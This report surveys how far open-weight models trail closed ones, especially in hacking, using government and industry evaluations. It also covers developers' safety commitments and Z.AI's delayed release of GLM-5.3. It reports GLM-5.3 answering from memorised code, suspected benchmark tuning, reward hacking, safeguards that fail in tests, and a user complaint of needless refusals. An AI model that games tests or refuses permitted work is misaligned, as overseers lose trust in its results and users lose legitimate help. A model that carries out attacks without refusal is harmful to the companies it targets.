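Kimi K3 shows how widely estimates for one model can vary. Arena voters preferred it to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) gave this result a sweeping headline, but notes that American officials had previously taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month gap. Cloutier and colleagues also found that K3 beat Fable 5 on their combined score for agent tasks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks earlier.

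On the Artificial Analysis index, however, K3 was behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with GPT-5.5, according to @IT. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, which makes the lag just under three months. On the Vals Index, which tests models on more practical work, K3 ranked only tenth. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was at least four months behind overall and most likely six. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, but he took into account that K3's published scores came from its most expensive setting, in which it often wrote far more text than its rivals.

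CAISI has not published a figure for the general ability of K3, the most capable open model of the summer. Its joint evaluation with Britain's AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. K3 therefore has no published result from the kind of test that put V4 Pro eight months behind.

RedMonk, as summarised by @IT, says the exact lag matters less than when open models became good enough for everyday professional use. RedMonk takes the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible standard and thinks open models met it in April 2026, or July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months, though RedMonk concedes that the figure depends on what "good enough" means.

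The newest estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), puts the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and the American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. It was published on the day Dborin's line was supposed to reach zero. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* had reported that K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, but a model can win one specialised test and still be three months behind overall.

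### Other sources of error

Some errors make open models look worse than they are. People who run private tests are often reluctant to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they use an outside hosting company that promises not to keep them. Such a company may run the model with a subtle fault that lowers its scores. According to the 17-benchmark study, this could inflate the measured lag, especially on private tests. Hosting faults can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

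Uneven testing can also distort the measured lag, because most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones. If nobody tests the first open model that could have reached a score, the lag is measured to a later one and looks too long. Luck has a similar effect, since the first model to pass a threshold is often one that scored unusually well by chance, and the side with more models has more chances to be lucky. The researchers tried to correct for missing models by discarding doubtful thresholds. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make most of these judgements and overruled it in some cases, always to keep a measurement it had rejected.

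Private tests are also not fully secret. OpenAI had access to some questions from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and developers of closed models could have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent the questions to those models. If closed models benefited from this, they reached some scores earlier than they otherwise would have, and the true lag on private tests is somewhat shorter than 8 to 10 months.

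Other errors understate the gap. Closed developers often have better models than the ones they sell. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They also estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after finishing Mythos, the model behind it, if training ended in mid-February. K3 overtook Fable 5 on their combined score about five weeks after Fable 5's release, which is five months after mid-February.

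The release date is the right one for estimating when attackers and other outsiders gain an ability, because they can't use a model that exists only inside a company. The end of training is better for judging how far open developers are behind technically. A fair comparison should use that date for the open model too, since open developers also test their models before release, but they seldom say when training ended.

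Benchmarks may also miss something that matters in real work. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work even though K3 scored higher, partly because Anthropic has built better products around its model. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 towards benchmarks at some cost to its performance on unfamiliar tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but his suspicion fits the results from private tests.

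### Whether the gap is widening

Open models are clearly closer to the frontier than they were in 2023, when open developers were more than a year from matching GPT-4. The evidence on how the gap has changed since R1 is mixed.

The 17-benchmark study found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. The same pattern appears on public and private tests, which share no questions, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one benchmark. The WeirdML results also suggest this pattern, but they end in 2025, and they are not independent evidence because the larger study includes WeirdML.

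Cloutier and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in August 2026. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the third era, that of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They say the time halves with every era. But the trend is based on very few comparisons, and it depends on which model they count as the first of an era. If they had started the third era with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, the time would have fallen by less than a third.

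The Artificial Analysis calculation also shows a large decline, from almost ten months for V3 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. The first figure is doubtful because, as yaroslavvb explains, the index uses tests hard enough for today's models, so early models score low and their ranking is unreliable. The calculation matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, but Cloutier and colleagues, using tests from the period, found V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which would put it about seven and a half months behind. The decline would then be smaller but still considerable.

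Much of the conflict between estimates comes from their timing and choice of tests. The 17-benchmark study came out before GLM-5.2 and K3, the models that did most to persuade people that open developers were catching up. Most evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from public tests, and Dborin found no narrowing when he gave other subjects as much weight as coding. On PortBench, the one private test with results for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, open models made no progress between April and June. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag in October 2026 that was longer than most general estimates from public tests.

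The lag on public tests probably shrank during 2026, to about three months by December, but nobody has shown that it shrank on private tests. Repeating the 17-benchmark study with K3.1 Pro would do much to settle the question. Artificial Analysis may also help, since PYMNTS reports that it rebuilt its index in the autumn so that developers cannot train on most of the questions.

Open models can fall further behind in ability even if they trail by the same number of months, because closed developers now release models much more often. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is fewer months behind than earlier open models were, but that more now happens in each month. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average time between leading closed releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 51 in the third. A four-month lag used to be about half the time between leading releases, and it now spans more than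 two of them.

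## How many months open models trail in hacking ability

Most estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. This figure is more useful than the general lag to a firm that might withhold its weights because of risk, since a model's rank in mathematics or essay writing is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with it.

Kimi K3 shows how far a model's lag in hacking can differ from its lag in general ability. On Artificial Analysis's general index, it was less than three months behind. UK AISI and CAISI also tested how well it could build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It built an exploit of the most serious kind for none of the 41 known flaws they gave it, while the most capable closed models built one for 20 on average.

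Hacking is also the dangerous skill researchers can measure best. A program can check whether a model has broken into a simulated computer, so testers don't need an expert to judge each answer. They can repeat the attempt many times without harming anyone. A realistic test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would require slow laboratory work with dangerous materials.

### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

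AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first analysis of how far open models trail. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them.

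| Level | Person who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Has 1–3 years of security experience | 25 |
| Practitioner | Has 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Has more than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This was true at all four difficulty levels, though the eight expert tasks are too few to show much on their own. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

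The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

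AISI's headline figure of four to seven months combines GLM-5.2's results on the two parts. DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on the network. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan. The distinction matters less to someone who wants the model to carry out the whole attack, since the attack fails either way. A skilled attacker who gives the model one task at a time can do the planning, so the four-month figure is probably the better guide for that person.

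In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag therefore seems to have shrunk by two or three months, but AISI warns against extending the trend. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. Those models came before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and the study couldn't show how soon open models would make the same jump.

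AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company.

The open models were also much cheaper on individual tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures are based on advertised prices, and real costs may differ because AISI ran the open models through other companies.

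Open models' low prices could make up for some of their lag, because models often do better when allowed to work longer. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested this on GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a limit of two million tokens, the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about three hours. With ten million, that rose to ten and a half hours. But more tokens don't always help. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled on AISI's network. Lyptus estimated that open models trail by about 5.7 months, near the middle of AISI's range.

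### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and the tests of Kimi K3

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. CAISI used different tests, so its agreement with AISI's results on narrow tasks makes that estimate more credible.

CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains the 41 flaws on which K3 was later tested, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model earns points for partial progress towards an exploit as well as for a complete one. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 38, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57. Although GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, newer closed models had already scored about twice as high or more.

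UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced the model. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. This GLM-5.2 score differs slightly from CAISI's earlier one. On AISI's simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5.

K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Transformer had given lower figures for both models. K3 was three to four months behind Mythos Preview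 if a single success is enough, but it had not yet caught up if the standard is success in most attempts.

The two institutes did not give K3's lag in months. They based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run. They called the results preliminary.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had completed none. Closed models began completing them in early 2026, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. K3 was about seven months behind by this measure.

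K3 failed a harder Irregular test, in which models must find new flaws in real software and prove that the flaws matter. Irregular thinks open models now struggle less with basic hacking knowledge than with reliably keeping a long operation going after setbacks. AISI's results fit this view, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on the network.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The table shows results from Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026).

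| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built within six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

By these figures GLM-5.3 leads at finding flaws and is well behind at exploiting them. The first result is weak, because GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 on CyberGym is only 0.7 percentage points. Z.AI ran GLM-5.3 once on 1,507 tasks, and the standard error of a score like that is:

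√(0.845 × 0.155 ÷ 1,507) = 0.009, or about 0.9 percentage points

A lead smaller than the standard error could easily be luck.

Models may also have memorised the software used in such tests. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. CyberGym uses known flaws, so its scores may partly reflect what a model saw in training, though Irregular's result doesn't show how much.

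On ExploitGym, Z.AI adjusted the time limit for how fast each model writes, at 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much as K3 in six hours. Comparing GLM-5.3's two-hour result with K3's six-hour result is fairer, because both models could write roughly the same amount. GLM-5.3 is still ahead, with 105 exploits to K3's 70.

Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2, and more than doubled the ExploitBench score within ten weeks of GLM-5.2's release. Z.AI calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. These accounts may both be true, if practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them.

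Outside tests support Z.AI's claim about exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report tests they ran at Anthropic. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. CAISI had also scored Mythos Preview at 57 per cent, close to Z.AI's later score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3. If the two models are about equal at this task, an open model matched April's jump in exploit building between four and five months later.

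Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has warned about the spread of such models, so it has some reason to stress what GLM-5.3 can do. CAISI, which has no product to sell, reached a similar figure. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

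Epoch AI estimates a longer gap. On 16 October Barry and his colleague Jaeho Lee reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, the hacking version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and that closed models had been at its level 6 to 7 months earlier. The date from which those months are counted could explain much of the difference from Anthropic's tests. Counting back from October gives March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared, which agrees with those tests, but counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6, which does not.

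GLM-5.3 also did better than K3 on Irregular's scenarios, completing three of 13 at least once. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 may have matched the closed models of the spring, but by the autumn the best closed model was again far ahead on long attacks.

### What a lag of a few months means

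AISI also measures hacking ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the lag can be converted into a difference in ability:

ratio of time horizons = 2^(lag ÷ 4.7)

If the best open model trails by four months, the best closed model can reliably complete tasks 1.8 times as long, and if it trails by seven months, 2.8 times as long. For example, if the open model could handle tasks that take a person one hour, the closed model could handle tasks of roughly two to three hours. The lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 would give a ratio of 2.4 to 4.4. These ratios are rough, and the latest are probably too low, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the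 trend.

The lag also doesn't show when criminals could first use an ability. CAISI and AISI compared what the models can do, so they tested closed models with the developers' outer filters off, but the public gets those models with the filters on. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A criminal could not simply have used Mythos Preview four months before GLM-5.3 came out. For many attackers, GLM-5.3 may have been the first model this capable that they could use freely, which would make the marginal risk of its release larger than a four-month lag suggests.

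Defenders can lose part of their head start if fixes reach users slowly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

The leading open models seldom refused to help in these tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests in one CAISI test but none of the ten exploit-building tasks in another. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while those on Anthropic's own models never failed in the same tests.

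### Biology

Much less is known about the lag in biology. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology and hacking tasks. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model was "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. This result is much vaguer than the hacking estimates and comes from one organisation's test of one model.

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how willing GLM-5.2 is to answer, but not how much it could help someone make a weapon.

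General science tests are an imperfect substitute, because a model can do well on olympiad questions without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent in CAISI's tests, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5 and 83 for Mythos Preview. Those gaps are far smaller than those on ExploitBench, so open models might trail by less in biology than in hacking.

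The hacking figure also can't be used to estimate the lag in biology, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its study. A firm that withholds a model because of biological risk therefore can't say even roughly how long an open model will take to catch up.

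## What safety commitments the new leaders have made and kept

Meta has published a safety framework, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI had not done so by June 2026. Meta published its framework in February 2025, more than a month after DeepSeek's V3 had overtaken Meta's best model. Neither company therefore had a framework when DeepSeek took the lead in open-weight models, although only Meta had promised to publish one.

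A company without a safety framework may still take precautions. Z.AI had no framework when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Companies can also run serious tests without ever describing them, or publish thresholds and later weaken them.

### Meta's framework

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers hacking, chemical weapons and biological weapons. It starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as a model breaking into a large, well-defended company network without human help. Meta then works out threat scenarios, or ways someone could cause such an outcome, and tests whether a model has the abilities each scenario requires. Based on the results, Meta assigns the model to one of three levels.

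| Level | What the model could do | What Meta said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant help with a threat scenario | Consider releasing it, with suitable safeguards |
| High | Help significantly, but not enough for someone to carry out the scenario | Keep it inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | "Uniquely enable" someone to carry out the scenario, with no way to reduce the risk | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |

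The word "uniquely" makes the top threshold depend on other companies. If Meta built a model that could carry out one of these attacks six months after Moonshot had published weights that could do the same, Meta could say that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack. The framework also considers only outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody can achieve them with existing tools. A rival's release can therefore lower the risk that Meta measures without making Meta's model any less capable. These rules apply marginal-risk reasoning and share its weakness, because each developer can point to the model released before its own.

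For a decision about releasing weights, however, the high threshold matters more than the critical one, because reaching it is enough to keep a model inside the company. Its definition refers to "significant uplift", without the word "uniquely", and testers have to measure that uplift against a baseline. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 35 with a rival's open-weight model and 40 with Meta's new one. Meta's model adds 30 successes over the search engine but only five over the rival's model. The choice of baseline could decide whether Meta releases the weights.

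Meta revised the framework in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, credits Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies threats and notes provisions on loss of control, which the 2025 version had not covered. But it lists Meta, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold. It recommends that Meta make its thresholds measurable and arrange audits.

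### What the Chinese developers signed

Meta had promised its framework in May 2024, when it and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. The companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, decide what they would do if a model crossed one, and publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

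Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax signed later. Z.AI had still not published a framework more than a year after the deadline, so it broke this part of its promise. Mistral, the French developer, also signed and has not published a framework either, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR's list of twelve developers with frameworks includes no Chinese company.

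In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them. The signatories promised to have testers attack their models to find serious threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to make staff responsible for safety. Singer finds some of the wording identical to the Seoul text, which he thinks probably inspired the Chinese drafters.

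The Chinese commitments focus more on protecting data and infrastructure, and one line calls for safety measures in open-source projects. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they don't centre on red lines. DeepSeek could therefore keep every promise it made in December 2024 without naming a level of hacking ability at which it would withhold a model. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive while trying to encourage the industry. He also notes that earlier pledges from the same industry alliance became the basis of Chinese regulations, so these commitments may matter more than their voluntary status implies.

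### What the six developers have done

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, contained almost nothing about misuse. The peer-reviewed version that Nature published that September included safety tests. DeepSeek rated R1's own safeguards as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said the model was much safer when combined with a separate system that screens conversations. That system protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. DeepSeek acknowledged that attackers could get around R1's refusals or remove them by fine-tuning.

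DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model uses a loophole to earn a reward in training without doing the task. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered this work in October 2026. In December, DeepSeek set conditions for releasing its most capable models, the closest it has come to a policy on withholding weights. The conditions appeared six months after the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its index.

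Alibaba has put more of its effort into tools. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that check prompts and answers for harmful content. The Future of Life Institute describes separate safety work by the Qwen team and by Alibaba's security staff, and says Alibaba discloses more than its peers about how its models misbehave.

Z.AI has been more open than the other Chinese firms in the index. It also worked with Concordia AI on the recommendations for open-weight developers that call for lower thresholds and tests against retraining, but that doesn't mean Z.AI has adopted them.

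In its July 2025 paper on Kimi K2, Moonshot reported attempts to trick the model into harmful answers, including by encoding requests and leading up to them gradually. It compared the results with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. There is less evidence about MiniMax and Xiaomi, and the index does not grade them or Moonshot. This gap is considerable for Xiaomi, because one of its models handled more than a quarter of the text processed by OpenRouter's ten most used open models in January 2026.

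The published tests of R1 and Kimi K2 mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or produces harmful text, which is useful for judging how it will treat ordinary users. A framework for open weights needs to address the harder question of what a capable attacker could do after training the refusals away. For hacking, the best public evidence of such capabilities has come from outsiders such as AISI, CAISI and Irregular, usually after the developer had announced the model.

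### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its summer index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, using evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators. The table compares Meta with the three Chinese developers and with Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade.

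| Subject | Anthropic | Meta | Z.AI | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | D+ | D− | D− | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B− | D− | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C− | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | B | D+ | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D− |

Meta's advantage is clearest in risk assessment and frameworks, where grades depend heavily on what a company publishes. It did worse than Z.AI and Alibaba on current harms, which includes safety benchmark results, privacy protection, incident response and governance of military use. The current harms grade therefore only partly measures how safe the models are, but Meta's result shows that a company with a framework doesn't always get the better grade for its conduct.

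The reviewers marked down all three Chinese developers for similar reasons. None had a full framework, a clear governance structure or a published whistleblower policy. The Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies, and it calls relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity". But Mistral and the American company xAI also got an F overall, and Mistral had the lowest numerical score of all nine companies.

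The index has some biases. Z.AI and Meta answered its survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so those two couldn't get credit for any practices they keep private. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. The grades are also averages, so they don't show how much the seven experts disagreed. It is easier to verify that a company has published no framework than that it deserves a D− or an F.

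### CAICT's tests

CAICT has tested Chinese models since 2024 and has direct access to the industry through an alliance of AI companies. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models (two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, these tests covered the safety of models that write code. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

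Eleven of the 15 models posed at least a medium risk by the standards of CAICT, a body under a Chinese ministry. An issue of AI Safety in China, probably describing the same tests, says most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In a joint test with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT also found sensitive content in 6 per cent of R1's reasoning. Another Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it.

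CAICT anonymised most of the results, so they don't much help a company choose between two models, and outsiders can't check whether a developer fixed a high-risk model before releasing the next one. Its categories also follow Chinese priorities, and "sensitive" content can include politics as well as dangerous instructions. Still, the tests show that Chinese developers undergo outside evaluation. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results.

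### How Z.AI held back GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 and said it would delay releasing the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Customers could still use the model from the start through Z.AI's coding products and online service, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

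Axios reports that Z.AI set up a programme that gave selected partners access in controlled environments for security work. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws if their maintainers asked. Z.AI said that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

Z.AI released the weights on 28 August, according to the Chinese site IT Home's report on *GLM-5.3* and the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*. Noze's date of 25 August doesn't fit the two full weeks of additional safety evaluation that Li Zixuan of Z.AI described to the Chinese press. Z.AI thus kept its promises to wait and to publish.

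The effect of the two weeks is much harder to judge. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives no results from the safety evaluation, and its hacking scores are the same as those Z.AI announced on 14 August. Either Z.AI didn't repeat the tests on the final weights, or its work left those scores unchanged. The work may have improved the model's refusals without reducing its hacking ability, but Irregular and Anthropic both found the refusals weak.

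A Hugging Face user, GrizzlyBear5678, made the opposite complaint in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, writing that the released model was so cautious that it sometimes prevented any work from getting done. This is a single anecdote, but it could be true alongside the test results, because a model can annoy honest users with needless refusals and still comply when someone knows how to phrase a request.

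Outsiders can partly check Z.AI's claims about helping defenders. The company said its systems, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge reports that Z.AI had publicly disclosed 53 of them at launch, about 2 per cent. Keeping the others secret is normal while projects prepare repairs, but it means outsiders cannot verify most of the total. Reports also differ on how serious the flaws are. My Big Plunge describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical.

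While Z.AI was still withholding the weights of its flagship GLM-5.3, it published those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions this release but gives no hacking scores for Flash. Z.AI had good reason to treat Flash differently if it is much weaker at hacking, but withholding the flagship's weights protected little if Flash is nearly as strong.

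Z.AI also changed the flagship's licence. GLM-5.2 had the MIT licence, but under GLM-5.3's terms, a company that sells access to the model as a service and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a Z.AI security review before using it commercially. Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The clause could improve monitoring on the largest cloud services, where many people might use the model, but it doesn't apply to smaller hosts or people running the model on their own machines. It also gives Z.AI some bargaining power over the biggest cloud companies.

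Both sides of the debate over open weights found support in the episode. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. It welcomes the release and suggests that the threat may be smaller than feared, because Kimi K3 built no complete exploits in British and American tests. But K3's results are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which did much better at building exploits. Brockman of OpenAI read the announcement as a warning that defenders had little time left.

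Z.AI's supporters can fairly say that it recognised a danger, told the public and accepted a delay while its rivals were competing for attention. But before it had finished testing, it had already announced roughly when it would publish the weights. Nobody outside the company knows what result, if any, would have led it to withhold them.

Z.AI was cautious in August, but without a framework it had no public rule by which anyone could judge whether it was cautious enough. If it had set a threshold for hacking before it trained GLM-5.3, outsiders could have compared the model's scores with that threshold. Partners would also have known what they were testing for, and Z.AI would have found it more embarrassing to publish a model that failed.

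### Moonshot's curbs on hacking

In late October, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service but before it released the weights, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for offensive hacking. This was a change from the summer, when K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks in government tests.

A curb's effect depends on where Moonshot applies it, since a filter on Moonshot's own service does not affect downloaded copies. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 12 days after launching the service. The curbs are evidence that Moonshot now treats hacking as a risk to manage, but so far this has not led it to keep its flagship closed.

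### What Beijing may require

A Chinese developer has less need to publish its own rules if the state will decide what it may release. China already regulates AI services offered to its public in some detail, particularly their political content. Those rules give the authorities much less control over a model that someone abroad downloads and runs. China's regulation of the most advanced models doesn't require regular adversarial testing and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules.

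The Chinese government has strong reasons to favour open weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that China has far less computing power than the United States, so it benefits when developers around the world improve its models. Published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to those models. They also let government offices, banks and the army run a model offline on secret data, with no supplier able to cut them off. Developers have commercial reasons too. Li told an interviewer in 2025 that Z.AI had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there wouldn't accept a Chinese company's online service.

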